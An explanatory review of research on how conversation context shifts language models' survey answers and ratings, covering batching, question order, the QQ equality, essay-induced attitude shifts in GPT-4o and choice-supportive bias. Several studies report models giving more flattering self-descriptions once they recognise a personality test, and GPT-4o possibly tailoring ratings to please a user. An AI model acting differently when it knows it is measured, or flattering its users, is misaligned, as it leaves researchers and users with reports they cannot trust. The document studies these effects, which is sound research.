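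Model size may also matter. *PERSIST*, a third-party summary of the study by Tosato and colleagues, describes opposite effects of history in large and small models. Sandhan and colleagues' results for two of the Llama models are consistent with this. History improved agreement on all five details for the 70-billion-parameter model and reduced it on three of them for the 8-billion-parameter model. But these are only two models, and results for the 405-billion-parameter model were mixed.

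*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) finds that scores can be stable across new conversations and still change within one. The researchers had six models play patients and fill in a standard questionnaire about eating-disorder symptoms. Across 50 separate runs, the typical variation was 2–4% of the average score for five of the six models, and 30% of the combinations of item and condition gave exactly the same score every time. When the researchers continued a conversation through nine neutral exchanges, the symptom scores rose in four of the five models tested. The exchanges had no obvious bearing on the symptoms, so the rise can't simply be the model agreeing with opinions expressed in them.

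Questionnaire scores can also stay nearly the same while the rest of a conversation changes. *Stable Personas* (2026) compared characters' self-ratings with an observer's ratings at turns 6 and 18 of a conversation. For characters meant to show a trait strongly, the self-ratings rose by an average of 0.20 points, while the observer's ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the character.

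*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured carryover outside questionnaires, testing how strongly a behaviour at one point in a conversation, such as refusing a request or making up a fact, predicted the same behaviour later. Refusals carried over most and invented facts least, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much like the open models. The effect disappeared when the conversation was incoherent. This suggests that a block of questionnaire items on one trait may produce more carryover than a mixture of topics.

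### The effect of the other questions

The questions in a model's history can change its score, as its earlier answers can. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five test in batches of 1 to 20 items. Each batch had a new session, and the model replied with one number per item. The answers were more flattering in larger batches. Psychologists call the tendency to give socially approved answers *social desirability bias*.

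GPT-4's scores moved in the flattering direction on all five traits:

| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The last column gives the change in standard deviations of human scores. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.20 standard deviations on average, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to roughly the top eighth. All eight models' scores moved in the same direction. Between batches of one and ten items, the shift ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4.

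Salecha and colleagues think the models recognised that they were taking a personality test. When shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time and PaLM 2 55%. When the team told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test and then asked a single question, its answers shifted about as much as they had when it was given questions in batches of five.

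That single-question test matters most for carryover, because the context held no earlier answer to agree with. Identifying this as a personality test was enough to change the score. In the batches, the model had the other items in its context before it gave its first number, so the shift there may also have come largely from the questions.

Rewording the items as negatives roughly halved the shift, to 0.54 standard deviations. A tendency to agree with every item would have made scores on the reworded items less flattering for four of the five traits, so it can't explain the remaining shift. Paraphrasing the items and changing the temperature made little difference. The paper dates all its experiments to August–December 2023, which can't be right for Claude 3 Opus, whose version number is dated February 2024.

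These results are compatible with those of Sandhan and colleagues, who measured how often answers repeated, while Salecha and colleagues measured which way the average moved. A model's answers can become both more flattering and more repeatable. Social desirability may explain part of the personality shift in the GPT models, since under cumulative administration they had usually seen enough items to recognise the test. A researcher could check this by showing a model the earlier questions without any answers.

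*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) tries to keep models from choosing an answer because it is more flattering. It pairs statements that measure different traits but are about equally desirable, as rated by language models, and asks the model which describes it better.

### Changing the order of the questions

Salecha and colleagues also shuffled the items, and the size of the flattering shift barely changed. But an average shift can stay the same while many individual answers change, so this result does not rule out the order effects that Tosato and colleagues found.

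Sandhan and colleagues compared three orders: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the five traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo kept similar profiles in all three. The profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed a lot, especially when the items were grouped by trait. The same two models also switched completely to C after the planted answers. Grouping puts related statements next to each other, which could strengthen both inference about the speaker and copying, depending on how the reversed items are arranged within each group.

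Question order affects people too. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* describes a Gallup poll from 6–7 September 1997 that asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and the same about Vice-President Al Gore. Half the respondents were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Clinton got a yes from 50% of respondents when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore's figure fell from 68% to 60%. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each came first but only 3 points when each came second, as if respondents had moved their second answer closer to their first.

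Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, points out that question order hardly changed the share of respondents in this poll who gave different answers about the two men. It was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. In both orders, about 78% answered yes to both questions or no to both.

This is an instance of the *QQ equality*, short for "quantum question". Let p_AB be the share of respondents giving a pair of answers when question A comes first, and p_BA the share when B comes first. The equality is

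p_AB(yes, yes) + p_AB(no, no) = p_BA(yes, yes) + p_BA(no, no)

The equality requires only that the total share of matching answers stay the same when the order of the questions changes. The rate of "yes" to each question may change, and so may the split between double yeses and double noes. Kang cites Wang and colleagues (2014), who found that the equality held closely in 72 sets of human data.

The prediction comes from a theory that borrows the mathematics of quantum mechanics, where the order of two measurements can change the results. The theory's developers call the prediction an "a priori and parameter free" test in *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements*, because they had no free quantities to adjust to fit the data. But models that aren't quantum can also satisfy the equality.

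### Why an equal pull leaves the total unchanged

Kang proves this with a simple rule. With probability r, a respondent repeats the first answer when the second question comes. Otherwise they answer the second question as they would have if it had come first. Let u be the probability of saying yes to A when it comes first, and v the same for B. In either order, the two answers then differ with probability

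(1 − r) × [u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v]

The part in square brackets is the chance that two independent answers differ. Repetition reduces this chance by the same proportion whichever question comes first, and swapping u and v leaves the formula unchanged, so the share of matching answers is the same in both orders.

In the Gallup figures, u = 0.50 for Clinton and v = 0.68 for Gore. If 40% of respondents repeat their first answer, Gore's rate when he comes second is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 68%, or about 61%, and Clinton's is 0.4 × 68% + 0.6 × 50%, or about 57%. The poll found 60% and 57%. The share of matching answers would be 70% in both orders, compared with 78% in the poll. Part of the difference may be that many people already had similar opinions of both men before the poll, while the rule treats the two opinions as unrelated.

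Kang notes that this rule fails as a general account of how people answer. It predicts the largest order effects where the two questions get very different answers when asked separately, but Wang and colleagues found almost no such relation (a correlation of 0.04). A language model, though, could realistically repeat its previous answer. A model that simply repeated its first answer to the second question 40% of the time would satisfy the equality exactly.

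The equality would also hold if the pull were equally strong but towards the opposite answer, as when a model that has said yes to "You trust people" tends to say no to "You distrust people". It therefore cannot distinguish content consistency from format copying.

The equality fails when the pull after a yes differs in strength from the pull after a no. Suppose a respondent repeats 60% of yeses but 40% of noes. With the Gallup rates, the two answers would differ 26.8% of the time if the Clinton question came first and 23.2% of the time if the Gore question came first. The equality would also fail if the pull were stronger in one question order than in the other.

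Idealised inference about a speaker would produce no order effect. In the mixture account, the first answer only reveals which speaker the model is continuing as, so the rate of "yes" to a question, averaged over all possible first answers, is the same whether the question comes first or second. The two answers still match more often than chance. The mixture account alone could therefore explain why people's opinions of Clinton and Gore were correlated, but not why Clinton gained seven points when the question about him came second. If a model's rates do change with the order, some other process must be involved, such as copying or a comparison between the two questions.

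### Testing the equality on a language model

Kang tested one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from old American surveys, including the 1997 pair on Clinton and Gore. Three were copies with new names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, in case the model had memorised the published results. The other five were new, and one asked whether each of two job applicants should get an interview.

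Kang read off the probability the model gave to each of the two permitted answers instead of sampling answers. For each pair of questions, Kang recorded the probabilities for the first question, inserted one of the two answers into the conversation, then asked the second question and recorded its probabilities. Kang did the same with the other answer, and repeated the procedure with the questions in the opposite order. Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probabilities of the second answers that followed it gives the joint probability of every combination, including those with first answers that the model would hardly ever give.

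Kang counted the equality as satisfied if the shares of matching answers in the two orders were within 2 percentage points of each other. Five of the 18 pairs met this standard. For one of the new pairs, the shares differed by 89 points.

The result is hard to interpret because most of the model's answers had probabilities close to 100%. Kang calls a pair *saturated* if one answer had a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. Human survey percentages come from many people with different opinions. The model's saturated answers are more like those of a single respondent who gives a definite answer every time, so one changed answer can move a rate from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

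Saturation can make the equality hold or fail. In one pair, the model answered yes to both questions with a probability of 39% and no to both with a probability of 61%. In the reverse order, it answered no to both every time. The two answers matched 100% of the time in either order, so the pair passed, even though reversing the order changed the rate of "yes" by 39 points for each question.

Part of the instability came from the option letters. For 13 of the pairs, the model answered with A or B, and Kang ran the test twice, swapping what the letters meant. On the Clinton and Gore pair, the answers differed 56 percentage points less often in one order than in the other under the first lettering, but 92 points more often in that same order under the second. The average, 18 points more often, describes neither result. Swapping the letters changed the verdict for four of the 13 pairs.

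Kang also told the model to answer as an average American adult would have in the year of the survey. Seven of the eight pairs tested this way were still saturated, and one pair that had passed easily now failed by the largest possible margin. The instruction did not produce the variety of answers found in a population, and Kang suggests combining several characters or models instead.

The audit found large order effects but couldn't identify their cause. It covers one model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and Kang makes no claim about other models.

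### Rating several qualities at once

The same problem arises when companies and researchers use language models to rate documents, because they often ask for several ratings in one request. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had four OpenAI models score one description of a business venture from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, including its team, its finances and its product. The models received ten separate prompts in one condition and a single form with ten fields in the other. The team collected 30 sets of scores per condition, then tested a reordered form in the same way.

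The table shows how many of the ten criteria had scores that differed significantly at the 5% level. The size of each shift is the average distance scores would have to move to turn one set into the other.

| Model | Separate prompts or one form | Largest shift | Form reordered | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 | 9.6 points | 5 | 4.5 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 9 | 11.2 points | 4 | 6.1 points |
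| GPT-4o | 9 | 15.3 points | 10 | 11.2 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 9.0 points | 10 | 12.3 points |

Asking for the ratings together changed 31 of the 40 scores. With 40 tests at this significance level, about two would differ by chance. Most of the shifts were small or moderate. GPT-4o had the two largest, 15 points for how well the summary was structured and 14 for whether the venture was worth investing in.

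Changing the order of the fields affected every criterion in the GPT-4o models but only about half in the GPT-5 models. The GPT-5 models were still sensitive to whether the criteria came together or apart. The presence of the other criteria may matter more to their answers than the position of each one, much as a batch of personality items changed GPT-4's answers regardless of the items' order. This is only a possibility, because the test used one venture description and four models from the same company.

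The form works like a battery of survey questions, so both the other criteria and the scores already written may affect a score. Camuffo and colleagues liken the difference between the two methods to context effects in surveys of people, where earlier questions influence later answers. They recommend separate prompts when the ratings are meant to be independent. Their comparison shows that the two methods give different scores, but without human ratings of the same venture, it can't show which method was more accurate.

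## Rating a person after writing an essay about him

An essay adds several hundred words to a model's context, all arguing for one side, whereas a survey answer adds only a few. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write an essay for or against the Russian president Vladimir Putin and then rate him. Its ratings moved towards the essay's position, and moved further when it was told it could choose which side to take. The team concluded that GPT-4o had developed "some functional analog to the human sense of self". That conclusion draws on decades of experiments in which choice has a similar effect on people.

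### Induced compliance in people

In an *induced compliance* experiment, psychologists get people to argue or act against their own opinion, then check whether the opinion has changed. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published the best-known one in 1959. Their participants did a dull job, turning pegs on a board, and then agreed to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Some were paid $1 and others $20. Afterwards, those paid $1 rated the job as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did.

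Festinger explained such results with his theory of *cognitive dissonance*. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory as saying that conflicting thoughts cause discomfort, which people relieve by changing one of them. "The job was boring" conflicts with "I said it was fun". A payment of $20 is enough to explain the lie, but $1 isn't, so the easiest way for people paid $1 to relieve the discomfort is to decide that the job wasn't so bad. Elliot Aronson later narrowed the theory to conflicts that threaten a person's view of themselves as moral or competent.

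In his *self-perception theory*, Daryl Bem proposed that people work out their own attitudes much as an observer would, from what they did and the circumstances. An observer would infer that someone who praises a job for $1 probably liked it, while someone who praises it for $20 may just have wanted the money. People can make the same inference about themselves without feeling any discomfort.

Choice matters in both theories, for different reasons. Lehr and colleagues give the example of someone who opposes single-payer healthcare but writes an argument for it. If an employer ordered the piece, the order explains it. The writer has no conflict to resolve and, on Bem's account, has learned nothing about their own opinion. If the writer agreed freely, the piece conflicts with their opinion or, on Bem's account, suggests that they hold a different one. People's attitudes usually change more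 when they think they had a choice, and sometimes only then. Experimenters therefore tell participants that they are free to decide, but make clear which decision would help.

Researchers first treated self-perception theory and dissonance theory as rivals. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* describes a later compromise, in which self-perception theory applies to people whose attitudes are vague and dissonance theory applies to people who clearly contradict themselves.

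### The essay and the four questions

Lehr and colleagues ran their first study in October 2024, holding 150 conversations with GPT-4o in ChatGPT's ordinary web interface with the memory feature off. In the opening prompt, they explained that they were collecting essays for a future experiment and told GPT-4o, "You can freely choose which type of essay to write." They then said they already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other. They needed essays in favour of Putin in 50 conversations and essays against him in another 50. In the remaining 50, the control group, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution, the bell curve used in statistics. Each essay was to be about 600 words long.

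The team then announced an "unrelated task". It told GPT-4o not to base its answers on the essay and asked it to rate its "true perceptions" of Putin from 1 to 7. The four questions asked how good a leader he was, how good he was for Russia, how effective his economic policies had been and how visionary he was. The team asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so that no rating could affect another. The essay and the instructions for writing it stayed in the context for all four.

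GPT-4o's average rating of Putin's leadership was 3.2 after an essay against him, 3.9 after the control essay and 4.7 after an essay in his favour. Its rating of his effect on Russia ranged more widely, from 2.4 to 4.6. The essays in his favour had little effect on its rating of how visionary he is, which was 5.1 after the control essay and 5.2 after those essays.

For the main analysis, the team combined the four ratings into one score and measured differences with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Psychologists often call a d of 0.8 large. Scores after the essays for Putin differed from scores after the essays against him by a d of 3.78. Compared with scores after the control essay, the difference was 2.16 for the favourable essays and 1.80 for the hostile ones.

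The four ratings also agreed with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84, which would normally be a good result for a questionnaire. GPT-4o couldn't see its other ratings when it gave each one, so the agreement can't have come from one rating influencing another. Part of it probably came from the essay, which pushed all four ratings in the same direction.

The results don't fit dissonance theory very well. Dissonance requires an essay that contradicts the writer's opinion, and GPT-4o's four ratings in the control group averaged 4.2, close to the neutral point of 4. It rated Putin as somewhat bad for Russia and as fairly visionary, so neither essay clearly went against a settled view. The positive and negative essays moved the combined score by about the same amount. Bem's theory, in which people with vague attitudes infer them from what they have done, fits these results better.

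### What the offer of a choice added

Lehr and colleagues recognised that a favourable essay might make later text favourable simply because it was in the context. They called this a "context window effect" and argued that it should not depend on whether GPT-4o had a choice. Their preregistered second study tested this with 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half of the conversations offered the same choice as before. In the other half, the researchers told GPT-4o that it "must" write a particular kind of essay and ended the prompt with a demand such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." Both halves used the same four questions and the same instruction to disregard the essay.

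The table shows the combined score, on a scale where 0 is the average of all the conversations and 1 is one standard deviation.

| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Difference between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| The same difference as Cohen's d | 3.23 | 4.18 |

The essays had a large effect even without a choice, with a difference between the two sides about three quarters as large as with a choice. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that people who are ordered to write an essay usually change their attitudes little. They accept that the effect without a choice may be a context window effect, and they base their claim about selfhood on how much larger the effect was with a choice.

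That increase was much clearer after essays for Putin. GPT-4o's score after those essays was 0.40 higher with a choice than without one (d = 0.98), while its score after essays against him was only 0.17 lower (d = 0.25, P = 0.030). P is the probability of a difference at least this large if choice had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

The weaker result also depended on how the team scored the answers. GPT-4o gave each rating in both words and numbers, and sometimes the two disagreed. It might describe Putin as "slightly to somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on the scale, and then give him 3.5. The team had not planned for this, and decided afterwards to score the words and numbers separately and combine them for the main analysis. For the essays against Putin, the effect of choice was significant in the verbal scores (P = 0.015) but not in the numerical ones (P = 0.069).

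Lehr and colleagues call this weakness "illusory". They argue that choice slightly raised GPT-4o's ratings in every condition, which added to the effect in one direction and hid part of it in the other. When they compared each group with the control group that had the same degree of choice, the effect was significant in both directions, including in the numbers alone.

This correction relies heavily on the control group. Choice added 0.27 to the effect of a hostile essay relative to that group, but 0.11 of that came from higher ratings in the control group, where the choice concerned an essay about statistics. That rise may be due to chance, since the control group's averages and standard deviations give a P of about 0.08. The evidence that choice strengthened the effect is therefore good for favourable essays but weaker for hostile ones.

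The separate questions show a similar unevenness. These are the average ratings on the original seven-point scale:

| Question | Against, no choice | Against, choice | For, no choice | For, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 3.24 | 3.10 | 4.22 | 4.55 |
| Effect on Russia | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.82 | 4.37 |
| Economic policies | 4.19 | 3.92 | 5.13 | 5.18 |
| Vision | 4.48 | 4.50 | 5.19 | 5.27 |

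Once the team took the control group into account, choice had a significant effect after both favourable and hostile essays only on the leadership question. It mattered only after favourable essays on the question about Putin's effect on Russia, and only after hostile ones on economic policy. On vision, it had no significant effect after either kind. Averaged over the four questions, ratings after the two kinds of essay differed by 1.0 points without a choice and 1.4 points with one.

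### Were the chosen essays more persuasive?

If GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice, their quality could explain the larger shift. Lehr and colleagues tested this by having another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin. Claude rated what the author seemed to think of Putin's leadership, how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear it was, and how satisfying it would be to a reader who shared the author's view. They had wanted to ask directly about persuasiveness, but Claude refused to call favourable essays about Putin persuasive.

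The essays written with and without a choice differed only slightly. Those written with a choice were a little more positive about Putin, averaging 6.4 instead of 6.3 for the favourable essays and 1.1 instead of 1.0 for the hostile ones. When the team adjusted for all four of Claude's ratings, the extra effect of choice fell only from 0.56 to 0.53.

That makes a large difference in quality unlikely, though many of the ratings were too close to the ends of the scale to leave much room for detecting differences. Claude gave nearly every essay about 6.9 out of 7 for clarity and rated the hostile essays almost at the bottom of the scale for positivity. The check also covers only the essays. The instructions that produced them were still in the context when GPT-4o rated Putin, and they could have affected its ratings of him directly.

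### The same essay supplied by the user

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a letter to the same journal, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reject the comparison with human dissonance. They reason that if writing the essay caused the shift, the model would have to treat text it wrote differently from text it was given. They repeated the first Putin study three times, with essays for and against him. In some conversations the model wrote the essay, and in others the user's message supplied it.

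The three experiments differed in how the text reached the model. The first used the chat interface, and the second used the API, which lets programs send text to a model. The third sent the whole exchange as one message, with labels attributing each part to the user or the model.

Ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay in every condition of all three experiments, including those in which the user supplied the essay. Cummins and colleagues present these results in a bar plot with 95% confidence intervals, but don't state the averages, sample sizes or effect sizes, or report a test of whether the shift was equally large regardless of who wrote the essay. The results show that an essay can affect a model's ratings even if the model didn't write it. Showing that authorship makes no difference would require experiments that keep the text the same and change only who is said to have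 written it.

Cummins and colleagues also object to treating the context window as one explanation among several. They write that "the context window is a fact, not a rival hypothesis", because everything a model produces depends on the text in front of it. Anyone making a claim about selfhood would have to explain why one particular piece of context had one particular effect. The critics see no evidence that the choice effect differs in kind from models' strong reactions to small changes in wording and formatting.

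This argument removes a false contrast, but calling every effect a context effect doesn't explain why offering a choice produced a larger shift than giving an order. Their experiments can't explain it either, because they repeated the study in which every prompt offered a choice, so they had no conversations without one for comparison.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that they had treated GPT-4o as a person. They say they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and had stated that the results did not indicate sentience. They also say in the abstract that new data "invalidate" their critics' evidence, but do not describe the data there.

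The two sides disagree more about what to call the result than about what happened. Lehr and colleagues had "cognitive consistency" in the title of their January 2025 preprint, then changed it to "cognitive dissonance" for the published paper. In an interview for Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, Lehr accepted that favourable text about Putin in the context would make later text more favourable, but maintained that this could not explain the effect of choice.

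### Choice, or the words that offered it

Text prediction could still account for it. A model that infers what kind of speaker produced the text, as the mixture account describes, would use the circumstances in which the essay was written as well as how favourable the essay is. Lehr and colleagues assume that context affects a rating only through how favourable the earlier text is.

Suppose that half of all possible speakers like Putin and half don't. When someone politely asks for a favourable essay and leaves the choice open, 90% of those who like him write one, and so do 50% of the others. The probability that the author of such an essay likes Putin is then

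0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25) = 0.64

If everyone has to write the essay, writing it is no evidence of the author's opinion, and the probability stays at 0.5. An essay the author chose to write is better evidence, so a good predictor should expect a higher rating after it. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is the same as Bem's. The model would be applying it to a character in a text, which doesn't require a self that wants to be consistent.

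This explanation is also incomplete. In the example, an essay written under orders reveals nothing about its author, yet GPT-4o's ratings shifted strongly after such essays. The essays' arguments or tone must have affected the ratings in some other way.

A less interesting possibility is that GPT-4o responded to details of the prompts that had little to do with choice. The no-choice prompts were more forceful, and "I insist" may have made the essay look like something the assistant wrote only because the user wanted it. That could have made the request to disregard the essay more effective. The choice prompts also described what the team already had and what it needed, which the others did not.

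Running the same prompts more often can't show whether choice or tone caused the effect. The 900 conversations in the second study used only six opening prompts. They precisely estimate how GPT-4o responded to those prompts, but they compare only one way of offering a choice with one way of refusing it. To show that choice was responsible, a researcher would need many versions of each, including polite orders and brusque offers of a choice. If the effect still depended on choice across all of them, tone would be a poor explanation.

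The last pilot study included a small test of this kind. Lehr and colleagues added a second no-choice prompt, which told GPT-4o that it had been randomly assigned to one side. On the combined scale, the difference between the two kinds of essay was 1.25 after an order, 1.64 after random assignment and 2.15 after a choice. The difference was larger after a choice than after either no-choice prompt, so the phrase "I insist" can't be the whole explanation. But replacing one no-choice prompt with the other also changed the result by 0.39, more than 40% of the gap between an order and a choice. Each condition had at most 20 conversations, so some of this may be chance.

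Adding an instruction to set the essay aside and give "true perceptions", which the early pilots lacked, also seems to have mattered. Lehr and colleagues compared versions with and without it, again with 20 conversations per condition. Choice increased the difference in ratings between the two kinds of essay by 15% without the instruction and by 58% with it. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o had been trying to please a user who seemed to like or dislike Putin, especially after an order, and that the instruction stopped this. It's equally possible that GPT-4o found it easier to set aside an essay it had been told to write, which would produce the same ratings.

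### An uneven set of pilots

Lehr and colleagues published all 12 pilots, so readers can see how dependable the choice effect was. The essay itself had a large effect throughout. Choice clearly increased that effect in the first two pilots, but the next two were inconclusive. The team then added a question after the essay, asking GPT-4o to agree that it had, or had not, chosen freely. By the team's count, choice had a significant effect in four of the next five pilots. Choice had no clear effect on ratings of Putin's leadership style, with or without this question.

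According to the Harvard article, the result was confirmed for the Chinese president Xi Jinping and the Egyptian president Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, but those tests were pilots with 80 to 120 conversations each. For Xi, the effect of choice was not significant until the team added the question about having chosen freely. The question makes the choice more noticeable, but the model's answer also adds a statement such as "Yes, I freely chose to write this" to the context. Later answers could be consistent with that statement as well as with the essay.

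The team had planned to run the main studies through OpenAI's API, but in a pilot there, GPT-4o often refused to answer. In the control group without a choice, it refused both the leadership question and the question about Russia in all 20 conversations. Severe refusals occurred only in the control conditions. So GPT-4o was often willing to rate Putin's leadership after writing an essay about him, but unwilling after writing about statistics. If a model gives an opinion only after an essay has supplied one, calling the result a change of attitude assumes that the model already had an attitude.

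Ratings also varied between ChatGPT accounts and from day to day. The team suspected that OpenAI was serving different versions of the model to different users. In the main studies, it therefore ran one conversation from each condition on the same account on the same day, so that these differences would not bias the comparison between conditions.

### Why d is so large

Lehr and colleagues describe their effect sizes as "enormous" and larger than any found in people. The comparison is doubtful because Cohen's d divides the difference between group averages by how much the ratings vary within each group. In a human study, ratings vary mostly because some people admire Putin and others despise him. Here the ratings came from repeated runs of one model with the same prompt, so they varied much less.

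The leadership question in the first study shows how much the spread of ratings affects d. GPT-4o's average rating was 4.71 after a favourable essay and 3.17 after a hostile one, a difference of 1.54 points. The standard deviation within each group was about 0.47, so d was 1.54 / 0.47, or about 3.3. If two groups of people differed by the same 1.54 points, but the standard deviation within each group was 1.5, d would be about 1.0.

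One of the pilots gives a more extreme case. When GPT-4o had no choice about which essay to write, its ratings of Putin's effect on Russia differed by 2.4 points between the two kinds of essay, and d was 5.9. When it had a choice, the difference was 2.9 points and d was 18.8. The difference was only about a fifth larger, but d more than tripled because the ratings within each choice group were almost identical. In the pilot about el-Sisi, the rating in the choice groups was 5 after every favourable essay and 4 after every control essay. The standard deviation within each group was zero, so d was undefined. Lehr and colleagues point out these problems in their account of the pilots.

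A researcher could also raise d just by lowering the temperature. The average difference could stay the same while d grew without limit, so d is of little use for comparing models with people, or even two models that vary by different amounts from run to run.

The difference in points is a better measure. In the second study, a chosen essay moved the leadership rating by about 1.5 points and the rating of Putin's effect on Russia by about 2, which are substantial shifts on a seven-point scale. Lehr told Harvard that people rarely change their view of a public figure so much after 600 words. That may be true, but the study didn't have people write the same essays and answer the same questions. Even if it had, most people would bring years of news and opinion to the task, and one model's average would be only a single case to compare with theirs.

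### Tests on other models

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the choice experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The three experiments by Cummins and colleagues come closest, but they did not vary choice. The evidence that choice increases the effect of an essay therefore comes from GPT-4o as it was in ChatGPT in late 2024. Reasoning before answering could help newer models disregard the essay, or it could give them more text to stay consistent with.

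Matyas and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, ran a related experiment with Gemma 2, an open model from 2024. They had it play characters who turn pegs for half an hour and then agree to tell the next participant that the job was enjoyable, for either $5 or $200. When Gemma 2 played a character without extra instructions, it showed none of the attitude change found in people. It showed very little when its characters rated household products, chose one to keep and then rated them again. After a difficult choice between similar products, the chosen one gained only 0.20 points on an eight-point scale, compared with 0.86 in the original human study.

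The human pattern did appear when the team added reasoning steps based on one of the theories. For Festinger's theory, the program looked for conflicts between the character's thoughts and behaviour, proposed three ways to resolve them and stored the chosen solution in the character's memory. With these steps, the chosen product gained 1.18 points after a difficult choice and 0.15 after an easy one. For Bem's theory, the character asked what kind of person it was and what such a person would do. These steps also produced a larger gain after a difficult choice than after an easy one.

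These successes are weak evidence about what models do unprompted, because Matyas and colleagues kept adjusting the simulations until they reproduced the human results. The failure of the plain version is more informative. Gemma 2's context included a dull job and an agreement to praise it for very little money, but the model did not adjust its ratings as dissonance theory predicts people would. The human pattern of justifying a freely chosen act therefore can't be an automatic result of training on human text. This doesn't contradict the Putin studies, which used a different model and a 600-word essay.

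*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) also uses the term "cognitive dissonance" for language models. It measures how trust and authority affect four models on topics such as vaccines, 5G and fasting, so it doesn't test whether a model's ratings follow an essay it chose to write.

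## Whether it matters that the earlier answer was the model's own

If GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved because it had written the essay itself, and not just because the text was favourable, the same essay by someone else should have moved them less. Researchers can test the same idea with a single survey answer by keeping the earlier answer fixed and changing only whom the conversation attributes it to. If content alone produces agreement, a B attributed to "you" should have the same effect on later answers as a B attributed to another model.

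The test also helps to detect format copying. A model that merely repeats letters should repeat the one in its context whoever supposedly chose it. If the model is instead making inferences about the speaker, its response should depend on who supposedly chose the letter, because an answer is better evidence about the person who gave it than about anyone else.

### Taking away the model's own answer

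Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models which of two figures was a city's latitude. In a second turn, they gave the model advice from a fictional language model and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer, and the researchers described the adviser as anywhere from 50% to 100% accurate. The model could see its first answer above the advice in half of the trials, and in the rest they replaced that answer's letter with "xx". The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions.

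The team counted a *change of mind* whenever the final answer differed from the first, even if the model could no longer see the first. To measure confidence, they converted the model's raw scores for the letters a and b into probabilities with the temperature formula. They used T = 3.3, chosen on 40,000 separate questions to make confidence match accuracy as closely as possible.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues call this effect *choice-supportive bias*, a term from research on human decisions. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed a visible first answer. When the adviser contradicted its first answer, Gemma switched in 39.2% of trials with that answer visible and in 85.0% with it hidden.

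Some of those switches came from random sampling rather than a change of mind. The temperature was 1, so a model that gives one of two options a probability of 80% will contradict itself 32% of the time if it answers twice from scratch (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Confidence is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which letter the software samples. With no advice and its answer hidden, Gemma's average confidence was almost exactly right. With the answer visible, it was 21 percentage points too high, although Gemma had received no new information about the city.

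After contrary advice, the same bias was useful. Suppose a model is 80% sure of b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks a. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in b should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep b. With its answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have on average, which in this example would take it to 37% and a switch to a. Seeing its own answer more than cancelled this overreaction. After contrary advice, its confidence was 30 points too low with the answer hidden and 9 points too high with it visible.

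Three other models, all from early 2025 or earlier, also kept more of their answers when they could see them. The first column of figures shows the drop in changed answers across all kinds of advice.

| Model | Fall when answer visible | Switched after contrary advice, answer hidden | Switched after contrary advice, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% |
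| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% |

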